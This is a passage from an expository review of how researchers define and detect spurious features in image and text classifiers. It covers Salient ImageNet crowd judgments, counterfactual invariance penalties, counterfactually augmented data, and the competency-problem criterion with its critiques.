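The training noise closely resembles the test noise, so the model may simply have learned to tolerate it. The penalty alone, which involves no noise, raised core accuracy by only about two points. But with both changes, spurious accuracy fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, whereas better noise tolerance alone should have raised it. The scores varied a good deal between training runs, so the evidence that the model relies more on the object is suggestive but not strong.

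Wang and colleagues have a method that needs fewer resources. They retrain only a model's final layer, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each affected class. This reduced the spurious gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes did not close the gap.

### Replacing the workers

The survey needed five crowd workers for every neuron, and other researchers have tried to use fewer people or none. Neuhaus and colleagues had one machine-learning researcher label all 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. A second person checked the features marked as spurious and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 features in 233 classes. Salient ImageNet has nearly twice as many, but Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful features and used stricter criteria. They also grouped neurons differently,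 and found the hummingbird feeder, which the original survey had missed even though it is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the human judge with software that outlines the object. They would mark a neuron as spurious if most of its heatmap falls outside the outline, which is a very literal reading of "part of the object."

Since 2025, several projects have used language models to judge what belongs to the object. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) works with classifiers that detect named concepts in an image and then use them to choose a label. In one version, GPT-3.5-turbo decides which concepts are spurious. Its instructions define a spurious concept as one that is not "a physical or anatomical attribute of the object itself" and that may correlate with the label because of dataset bias,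 with "background scenery" as an example. Waterbirds is one of the datasets, so the instructions more or less determine that the model will classify water as spurious.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, ask GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, then discard any that are part of it, such as the screen of a laptop. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each remaining item, and the researchers compare a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. On one dataset of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the most influential item was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Picking the largest gap from a list exaggerates the typical effect, although the researchers did compare their gaps with a random baseline. People who checked the detector agreed with it about whether an item was present in at least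 90% of cases, but that check didn't cover GPT-4's decisions about what is part of the object.

A judge's errors can also end up in the training data. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), software alters one feature of an image and a vision-language model decides whether the change is relevant to the task. In one example, the model called a change to a person's eyebrows irrelevant because it didn't affect whether they wore glasses. An image keeps its old label if the model calls the change irrelevant, and otherwise gets a new label from the same model. The classifier then trains on both kinds of images. If the model wrongly calls a change irrelevant, the classifier learns to ignore a feature that matters to the task.

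In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a model proposes attributes and human annotators correct them. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for spurious features in text without human annotators, then edits the text to test whether a trained classifier uses them. A sentence has no object with an outline, so judging text requires another way to decide what belongs to the label.

### Where "part of the object" stops working

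Singla and Feizi changed their definition of a spurious feature before publishing it. In their first trials, they told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, since people can still recognise a dog when its limbs are missing from the picture. The researchers changed the question to whether a feature is part of the object, which made limbs core. The correction was sensible, but they had evidently judged limbs to be core before they had a definition that classified them that way.

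The word "always" in the published definition causes another problem. A duck's feet are usually hidden when it swims, so they are not always visible in a photograph. If "always" instead means that the feet are part of the duck whether visible or not, then a dog that has lost a leg is a counterexample. The workers did not face this problem because they only had to judge whether the highlighted region was "some part of the main object".

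Wang and colleagues describe a spurious feature as one that is not essential to the class and can also appear in images of other classes. Their example of a core feature is an otter's fur, but beavers have fur too. Appearing in other classes therefore can't separate core from spurious features, so the distinction depends entirely on what counts as "essential". Neuhaus and colleagues face the same difficulty and admit that a proper definition is hard to give. They call a feature correlated with a class if it appears in some images that contain the class object and some that don't, and spurious once a classifier picks it up. Fur meets both conditions. Their labellers avoided the problem by returning to the original criterion and marking a feature only if it showed an object "not belonging to the class".

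That criterion works best for things with clear boundaries, like animals. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers judged all five features spurious, and in the full survey this happened for 15 classes. The network may have been ignoring the objects. But a space bar is defined by its place on a keyboard, and a plain strip of plastic on a table would be hard to identify. The neighbouring keys may be the best evidence of what it is, even though they are not part of it. The criterion also works in only one direction. A wheel is core for "car" because it is part of a car, but the car is spurious for "car wheel" because it is not part of the wheel.

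Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which have no specific location for a heatmap to outline. But it doesn't always miss them. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, some heatmaps highlighted the face instead of the hair, and they noticed that the people in the highest-ranked photographs appeared to share a race. They could see this only by comparing several faces, since each heatmap just showed that the neuron responded to a face.

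Workers also had to interpret the heatmaps, and they sometimes did so differently. One neuron for "Alpine ibex", a mountain goat, counted as spurious by three votes to two. The three who voted spurious wrote that the highlighted region was the mountain or the background, and the other two wrote that it was the ibex. Presumably they all agreed that a mountain is not part of the animal and disagreed only about what the heatmap highlighted.

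Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their core accuracy is incomplete because the survey may miss some spurious features. An appendix gives a more formal definition, in which the label and the spurious features are statistically independent once the core features are known. In the waterbird example, someone who already knows everything about the bird learns nothing more about the label from the lake. They also call this definition incomplete, because there may be other confounding factors.

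### The albatross on the form

By this criterion, the water behind a waterbird is clearly spurious because it is not part of the bird. The survey is weak evidence for that classification, though, because the researchers had already made the decision for the workers. The form gave "water in the background of albatross" as an example of a region to classify as background, and the albatross is one of the waterbirds in Waterbirds.

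Whether the water counts as core or spurious also depends on whether people are asked about the object or its definition. Singla and Feizi's published wording is "part of the object definition", and since it would be hard to define "waterbird" without mentioning water, a literal reading might make the water core. The question on the form was about the main object instead, which makes the water spurious for a duck or an albatross. Wang and colleagues note that water is not spurious for ImageNet's class "lakeshore".

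A spurious feature can still be useful, as when the lake behind a bird helps identify it in fog. In Singla and colleagues' "matchstick" example, the glare of the flame can hide the stick, and the flame is then good evidence that a match is there. They still count the flame as spurious because it is not part of the match.

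## Asking whether changing the feature should change the prediction

Another way to judge a feature is to change it and ask whether the correct label should change too. A picture of a duck in front of a lake still shows a waterbird if an editor replaces the lake with a forest, but not if the editor replaces the duck with a sparrow. This criterion also works for text, because the feature doesn't have to be an object with an outline. However, it requires a precise account of what it means to change one thing and leave everything else alone.

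### Setting a variable by hand

An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves alone everything that the variable doesn't cause. This differs from selecting cases where the variable already has that value. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the difference with an online forum where users can show a male or female icon, and posts with the female icon receive fewer likes. The icon might put readers off, but users who choose it may also write about topics that attract fewer likes under either icon. An intervention would assign the icons by coin toss, so that they had no connection with the topic.

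A *counterfactual* concerns a single case, such as how many likes a particular post would have received with the other icon. If Y(1) is the number of likes with the female icon and Y(0) the number with the male icon, we can observe only one of them, because the post had one icon. Choosing the icon by coin toss for many posts lets us estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0), but it doesn't reveal both numbers for any one post.

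With a classifier, the counterfactual is a different input. Suppose a model predicts diagnoses from doctors' notes, and each hospital has its own writing style and its own rate of disease. Let X be the note and Z the hospital, so that X(z) is the note that would exist if a doctor at hospital z had written about the same patient. That note doesn't exist, but if someone can produce a good imitation, we can run the model on the original and the imitation and compare its predictions.

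### Dividing up the text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, built a definition on this idea. They wanted to make sense of "stress tests", in which someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Let Z be an attribute that should not influence the prediction. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

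f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps on a set of inputs that has probability zero.

To work out which models satisfy this, we would ideally list every property of the text and its causes, but that is hopeless for a property like tone. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the text into three parts according to how each relates to Z and to the label Y. The table gives examples of these parts for two tasks.

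| Part of the text | Predicting a review's helpfulness votes, with sentiment as Z | Predicting a film's star rating, with genre as Z |
|---|---|---|
| Not influenced by Z | The topic, if it doesn't depend on sentiment | General praise, such as "well made" |
| Influenced by Z, with no causal link to Y | Cheerful wording that readers ignore when they vote | Genre vocabulary, such as "haunted house" |
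| Causally linked to both | Extra detail that enthusiastic reviewers add | The name of an actor who is good only in comedies |

They prove that a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the part that Z does not influence.

### Two causal directions

The two tasks in the table differ in whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. People vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues call this prediction in the *causal* direction. A model fails the invariance condition here if its answer changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". With star ratings, the reviewer writes the text to explain an opinion they already have of the film, so the label causes the text and prediction is *anti-causal*. Here a model fails the condition if its answer changes when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, becomes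 "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

In both tasks, Z can be correlated with the label even though neither causes the other. One reason is confounding. For example, people who review books may be more positive than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark a review as helpful. Positive reviews would then receive more helpful votes, even if no reader cared about sentiment.

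Another reason is *selection*, where whether an example gets into the dataset depends on both Z and the label. Suppose a site lists 100 good and 100 bad horror films, and the same numbers of romantic comedies, so genre is unrelated to quality. The dataset, however, includes only films with at least 100 reviews: 50 good and 5 bad horror films, and 90 good and 90 bad romantic comedies. In the dataset, 91% of horror films are good, compared with 50% of romantic comedies. A model trained on it can learn to treat "haunted house" as a sign that a film is good, and will then overrate the bad horror films that the dataset left out.

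The correlation can also arise through the text itself. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, and readers may find the detail helpful, in which case sentiment affects the votes. Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* only if it has no such connection. Formally, Y must be independent of X once we know Z and the part of X that Z does not influence. The extra detail violates this condition because it helps predict the votes even when we know the topic and the sentiment.

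When an association isn't purely spurious, an invariant model may have to ignore good evidence. In an extreme case from the paper's appendix, the input is a single signal that appears only when the label and Z are both 1. The signal therefore guarantees that the label is 1 in every possible dataset. But because the signal depends on Z, an invariant model must give the same answer whether or not it appears.

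### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

We can't check the definition directly, because it refers to texts that nobody wrote. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived statistical patterns, or *signatures*, that every counterfactually invariant model must show in ordinary data where someone has recorded Z:

- If the label causes the text, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.
- If the text causes the label, and Y and Z are correlated through confounding but not selection, f(X) is independent of Z.
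- If the text causes the label, and Y and Z are correlated through selection but not confounding, f(X) is independent of Z given Y, provided that the association is purely spurious.

The star ratings show why the first pattern is conditional on the label. If comedies have higher ratings in the data, a model that predicts every rating perfectly will give comedies higher predictions on average, even if it never uses the genre. Requiring its predictions to be independent of genre would make them less accurate. Among films with the same rating, though, its predictions should not vary with genre.

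When helpfulness votes are the label and are confounded with sentiment, conditioning on the label can make a model's predictions correlate with sentiment even if the model is invariant to it. Suppose a model considers only how well written a review is, and that at every level of writing quality, book reviews are more positive and get more votes than other reviews. A badly written review with many votes is then probably a book review, and so probably positive. Among reviews with many votes, bad writing therefore goes with positive sentiment, so the model's predictions are correlated with sentiment.

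To push a model towards the right pattern, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The *marginal* penalty measures the distance between the model's predictions for Z = 0 and its predictions for Z = 1, using a standard measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The *conditional* penalty measures the same distance separately for each label and adds the results. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, which compares several environments, this method can work with a single dataset, but someone has to know the causal structure to choose the penalty.

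Invariance gives some protection against distribution shift. The invariant model that was best on the training data is still the best invariant model on new data where the correlation between Y and Z has changed, provided that the causal structure and the overall frequency of each label stay the same and that conditions similar to those for the signatures hold. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies the theory to texts from several sources when the link between source and label changes. If a model's predictions are independent of the source given the label, its overall performance depends only on how well it does on each label and how common each label is.

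### Passing the check without being invariant

Every invariant model shows the right signature, but so do some models that aren't invariant. Suppose a model predicts "good" for comedy reviews that start with a vowel and horror reviews that start with a consonant, and "bad" for all others. If half the reviews of each genre and rating start with a vowel, the model predicts "good" for half the reviews in each genre at every rating. Its predictions are then independent of genre, with or without conditioning on the label, so it passes both checks. Yet changing a review's genre while keeping its first letter would always reverse the prediction.

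This is a version of an argument by Fawkes and Evans (2023). *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* proves that, for a model with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions limits how often its predictions would change under an intervention. Veitch and colleagues had already acknowledged that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, and they consider this gap unavoidable without counterfactual data. Training is unlikely to produce my vowel rule by accident, so the penalties may still help in practice, but only experiments can show whether they do.

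Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing affected by Z. If Z affects every variable, an invariant function must give the same output for every input. This matters most when Z is race or sex, since many researchers argue that these affect nearly everything a dataset records about a person. "Almost all" is meant mathematically, over the space of possible causal models, and Fawkes and Evans leave open how common the exceptions are outside the discrete case.

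### Shoe reviews and swapped adjectives

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT. In the first experiment, they took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and added one of two meaningless suffixes to the words "the" and "and", so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix matched the label, a high or low star rating, only 30% of the time. A model could therefore use the suffix to predict the opposite rating. The counterfactuals are exact because swapping the suffix changes nothing else.

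Ratings cause review text, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one under the theory. With this penalty, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and making a model insensitive to the suffix could greatly reduce its accuracy on ordinary reviews.

The second experiment used real sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. One group of models predicted whether a review had many helpfulness votes, which is a causal task, and another predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which is anti-causal. In training, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the label being predicted. The invariance test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions more stable in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made the clothing models more sensitive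 to the swaps than with no penalty.

They then varied the correlation in the test data. When 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones had many votes, a helpfulness model trained without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set but performed better when the correlation differed.

These results support the theory, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers created the correlations themselves, by choosing which reviews to keep or by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so they knew which penalty to use. Swapping adjectives from a list is also a crude way to change a review's sentiment.

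A third experiment used a correlation that was already in the data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The task is anti-causal because workers wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, though it slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty didn't help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, so its accuracy on the worst combination was zero.

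### Models that ignore too much

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant, so invariance can't be the only requirement. Feder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should alter the label and checks whether the prediction changes.

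Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used crowd workers to produce sensitivity tests by hand. The workers were asked to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "worst ever" scene into one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained only on the original reviews was 79.3% accurate on those reviews but 55.7% accurate on the rewritten ones. Training it on both sets raised its accuracy to 81.7% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. The rewritten reviews keep their genre but not their sentiment, so genre no longer helps predict the label in the combined data.

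An LSTM trained only on rewritten reviews correctly classified 89.1% of other rewritten reviews but only 62.5% of the originals. The rewritten texts evidently have misleading patterns of their own. BERT's accuracy fell less on the film reviews, but it fell by more than 30 points in a similar experiment with sentence pairs. All of these models are old, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems.

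Training a model to keep its answer when the label stays the same can make it worse at changing its answer when the label changes. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on MNLI with random synonym substitutions, which are meant to preserve the label. This reduced how often a program that searched for damaging synonyms could change the model's answer, from 36.6% to 10.6%. But the model also kept its answer more often when the program replaced a word with its antonym. That failure rate rose from 57.5% to 63.3%, and for a related model, RoBERTa, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Not all of these are real mistakes, because some antonyms don't affect the correct answer, but that is true both before and after training. When Chen and colleagues also trained BERT to separate sentences from their antonym versions, one variant reduced the antonym failures to 34.3%, while synonyms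 changed its answer 25.7% of the time.

The same trade-off occurs with images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. The researchers found changes within this limit that made people see a different digit. On those images, the classifier agreed with people 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when a person had. The guarantee still held, but it required the classifier to ignore changes that affect which digit people see.

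A better measure of "small change" might prevent this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. We need to know a good deal about the label before we can tell which changes should leave it the same.

### Who chooses Z

The definition of counterfactual invariance assumes that Z has already been chosen. Veitch and colleagues write that whether a dependency is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst", and that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in some applications. The condition therefore specifies what it would mean for a model to ignore genre, but we can't use it to decide whether the model should.

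Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a feature is spuriously correlated with a label if intervening on the feature would not affect whether the label applies. This criterion concerns the label rather than what a model ought to do, which seems like an improvement because it depends less on the analyst. But someone still has to decide whether the label applies to the edited text, and people make different edits. When two workers edited the same review to reverse its label, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews.

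Much of that disagreement is harmless, since there are many ways to make a long review negative. It becomes a problem if we treat everything the workers left alone as spurious. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers may change only a few of the features that bear on the label. If a worker changes "brilliant" to "dull" but leaves "I saw it twice", the unchanged phrase appears with both labels and looks as irrelevant as the genre.

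Software can suggest candidates for Z. Before it edits any text, *UNMASK* looks at training examples where a cue appears without its usual label. If the model predicts that label more often there than when the cue is absent, *UNMASK* passes the cue to the next stage. This is a sensible way to find features a model relies on, but "excellent" would probably pass too, because a negative review containing it may mislead a model.

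Even after someone has chosen Z, it may be unclear what changing it involves. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether a writer's location affects their subject matter or only their spelling. They also report doubts about whether it makes sense to intervene on a person's race, and mention a proposal to vary observable stand-ins such as names instead.

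### When software makes the edits

Human edits are expensive, so researchers increasingly use generative models to edit texts instead. An edit that changes little is not necessarily a good one, because a true counterfactual includes the consequences of the intervention. A horror film remade as a romance would have a different plot and probably a different cast, so a review of it would differ in many places. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) similarly notes that removing every reference to a sensitive attribute from a long text can take many edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable to generate and approximates them with rewrites by language models.

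Edits that change things Z doesn't cause are the more serious problem. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change only one attribute. To see how much this matters, the researchers added errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of the initial vowel on the score from a *reward model*, which rates the quality of a text. The true effect should be about zero. One review with errors scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's version without the initial vowel scored −5.6. The two-point difference came from the corrected spelling, but a simple comparison would attribute it to the initial vowel.

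Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o turned the rewritten review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate stayed near zero however many errors they added. The correction is guaranteed to work only if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute. They also note that there is no ground truth for the quality of a counterfactual, so judging the rewrites is subjective.

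Other methods have similar problems. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) edited a language model's knowledge of where the Louvre is and regenerated sentences that had placed it in Paris. The new sentences were mostly similar in meaning, but unrelated parts had also changed. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that two models can fit the same observed data and causal diagram yet imply different counterfactual images. More photographs of ducks on lakes would therefore not necessarily determine what a particular duck would have looked like on land.

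A person can check whether an edit preserved the label. In a user study for *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), most participants agreed that the edited images kept their labels. This is the right check for an invariance test, but an edit can preserve the label and still change several things about the image. If the prediction then changes, the model has made a mistake, but we don't know which change caused it.

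### Moving the duck to the forest

This test is unusually easy to apply to Waterbirds because its birds are already cut-outs. If we paste the same duck onto a forest and change almost nothing else, the correct label is still "waterbird", so the water is spurious. Kaushik and colleagues make the same point about a similar case, writing that "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull".

Their account is harder to apply to photographs of wild birds. They also attribute spurious associations to confounding rather than to a causal path. That fits Waterbirds, where the researchers chose which birds to pair with which backgrounds. But a wild duck is on a lake partly because it is a duck. That is a causal path, so their description would make the association genuine. The question about intervention gives a more useful answer here. Carrying a duck into a forest doesn't make it a landbird, so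 the water is spurious in wild photographs too.

However, moving a real duck into a forest would change more than the background. Its feet would be visible and it would stand differently, so a model that passes the test with pasted ducks might still fail on a photograph of the real one. As before, the water would be a core feature if the task were to sort birds by habitat.

Counterfactual invariance is also a strict requirement when fog hides the bird, because an invariant model can't use the lake as a clue the way a birdwatcher would.

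## When a word that predicts the label counts as spurious

To test a feature by intervention, someone has to edit a text and decide on its new label. Counting how often a word appears with each label takes much less work, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) offers a criterion that needs only those counts. The paper holds that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even for words like "amazing", which most people would expect a model to use.

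### The case against "amazing"

Gardner and colleagues accept that a film review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive, and that a system for sorting reviews would do well to use the word. But a fluent speaker knows that "amazing" also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and that "It's amazing that anyone finished this film" is not praise, so they wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlation to how often reviewers choose the word, not to how English expresses an opinion.

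They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every feature xᵢ,

where xᵢ might record whether a text contains a particular word. All the information then lies in how the words combine. This is an assumption about the task, not something they measured, and it suits researchers who want to find out whether a machine understands language, not those who only want to sort reviews. Gardner and colleagues also admit that treating words as the "simple" features is somewhat arbitrary.

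### How a slight bias becomes a large z

Real datasets are rarely this balanced, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. Suppose a person draws examples from an unbiased source, where "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative texts. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative text, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Out of 100 draws that contain the word, all 50 positive ones survive, along with 50(1 − r) of the negative ones. The positive share is therefore

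p(y | x) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 1/2 when r is 0, 2/3 when r is 0.5, and 1 when the person rejects every negative example. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people work this way, only that the results look similar.

Collecting more data by the same method doesn't remove the bias. The observed share just settles more tightly around 1/(2 − r), with a variance of (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n) for n occurrences of the word. (The paper prints the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, which looks like a slip, since it gives 1/(16n) instead of the usual 1/(4n) when there is no bias. The test below doesn't use that formula.)

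To check a word for bias, they compare its observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that we would expect without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Suppose a word appears with the positive label 55% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.18. If the word occurs 100 times, z = 0.05/0.05 = 1, and an unbiased source would produce a z at least that high about one time in six. If it occurs 10,000 times, z = 0.05/0.005 = 10, which essentially never happens by chance. The word is equally biased in both cases, so a high z is strong evidence that a correlation exists but doesn't show that it is strong.

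Whether a word counts as an artifact depends partly on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues define an artifact as a statistically significant deviation. They found many fewer artifacts in a random 24% of one dataset than in the whole, though the people who wrote the examples presumably had the same habits in both.

### Ordinary words in SNLI

That dataset was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary at a significance level of 0.01, divided by 28,000 to allow for the number of tests. This requires a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if at least about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

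A great many words passed the threshold. Some were already well known, such as "nobody", which almost always appears in contradictions. Earlier researchers had found these by ranking words by pointwise mutual information, which gives the same ranking as p̂ when a dataset has equal numbers of each label. The z-test also picked out common words with slight deviations. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment (the second sentence follows from the first).

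To test whether models learn these slight correlations, the researchers gave ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, inputs with a single word in one sentence and nothing in the other. The model had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

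As Gardner and colleagues say, a one-word input is very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence. A person forced to label the single word "nobody" would also have to guess, and might well choose "contradiction". The experiment shows that the model has learned the correlations, but it is weak evidence that they cause mistakes on real sentences.

Gardner and colleagues' analysis of a second dataset raises a problem for their criterion. The task is to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" goes with the verb, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" goes with the noun. The features are pairs of a verb and a preposition, and some predict the answer almost perfectly. After "have", for example, a phrase with "of" hardly ever belongs to the verb. Gardner and colleagues write that such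 pairs are not artifacts, because the decision is nearly deterministic. This is sensible, but their definition has no such exception, so they must have used their knowledge of English to make it.

### Pizza, sushi and "not"

Eisenstein's main objection in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) is that this criterion treats all predictive words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hardly any who use "amazing" as an insult. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

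Eisenstein makes this precise with a small grammar that generates sentences about food. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective phrase, as in Eisenstein's example "The pizza was not too greasy". The grammar first chooses a food and an opinion together:

- pizza with praise, or sushi with criticism: probability (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza with criticism, or sushi with praise: probability (1 − α)/4 each

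If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. "Pizza" then appears with praise 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of the time, which violates the condition for a competency problem. Yet the label is counterfactually invariant to the food. Swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes the opinion a sentence expresses, because the opinion depends only on the verb and the adjective.

Two more parameters control negation. A sentence of praise uses a plain verb and a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise negates a negative adjective. A critical sentence uses a plain verb and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise negates a positive one. The table shows how often each kind of sentence occurs for two choices of these parameters, when praise and criticism are equally common.

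| Sentence | Opinion | β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is delicious | Praise | 25% | 45% |
| It isn't disappointing | Praise | 25% | 5% |
| It is disappointing | Criticism | 25% | 40% |
| It isn't delicious | Criticism | 25% | 10% |

When both parameters are one half, "delicious" appears equally often in praise and criticism, and so does "not". Neither word alone predicts the label, but together they determine it, and changing either one reverses it. A word can therefore affect the label without predicting it, just as "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it.

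With the more realistic numbers in the last column, "delicious" goes with praise 82% of the time and "not" goes with criticism 67% of the time. Gardner and colleagues would call both correlations spurious, although nobody has selected the examples unfairly. The writers negate some kinds of sentence more often than others. Every word is uninformative only if α is exactly 0 and both negation parameters are exactly one half. A larger grammar would need many more coincidences like these, so Eisenstein expects the condition to hold very rarely.

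Eisenstein concludes that we should worry about correlations where a word predicts the label but swapping the word leaves the label unchanged. This is true of "pizza" but not "delicious". I think these correlations are more fragile, since tastes in food vary between groups of reviewers more than the meaning of "delicious" does. But we can't identify them from counts alone, because we also have to know that the subject of a sentence doesn't determine the opinion. Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of spuriousness requires this kind of knowledge.

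Even that knowledge doesn't explain the common intuition that a model shouldn't rely on negation words, which predict contradictions in datasets like SNLI. This intuition got many researchers interested in spurious correlations in text. But in the grammar, "not" and "delicious" behave the same way under both criteria, so objecting only to "not" requires another reason. Eisenstein suggests that we might prefer each feature to bear directly on only a few tasks, which would favour "delicious" as a sign of opinion over a word as general as "not".

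### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, try to explain what is different about "not". They use two quantities from the study of causation. For a word x and a label y:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would stop being y if we replaced x with something else, in texts that contain x and have the label y.
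- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the label would become y if we put x in, in texts that lack x and have a different label.

A word's necessity and sufficiency for a label both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. For the title "Titanic" in a film review, both are about zero, because changing which film a review is about rarely changes whether it is favourable. An exception is a review that calls another film as good as *Titanic*.

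Negation is different. In one of their examples, the first sentence states that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the second that it "will not grow", so the two contradict each other. If we blank out "not", we can't tell what the label should be, so the word is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to a random sentence doesn't usually make it contradict another. A good model therefore has to use "not", but it shouldn't answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

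Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, and call the feature spurious if this is above zero. "Titanic" and "not" are then both spurious, but only "Titanic" is irrelevant. The definition is very strict, since a feature is non-spurious only if it produces the label in every context. They admit that context can arguably change the effect of any feature in language, which would make all features spurious. They suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its sufficiency is high, but they don't give a cut-off. Their view of which words are spurious is close to that of Gardner and colleagues, but they usefully add necessity, which separates the words that a model should ignore from the words that it should combine with others.

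They estimated necessity by masking a feature, having a language model fill the gap with something else, and relabelling the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 randomly chosen examples, so the first two figures are rough.

### Testing the two kinds of feature

Joshi and colleagues then compared how standard methods handle word overlap, which is necessary, and punctuation, which is not. For punctuation, they altered MNLI so that the second sentence ended in "!!" in a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were labeled neutral.

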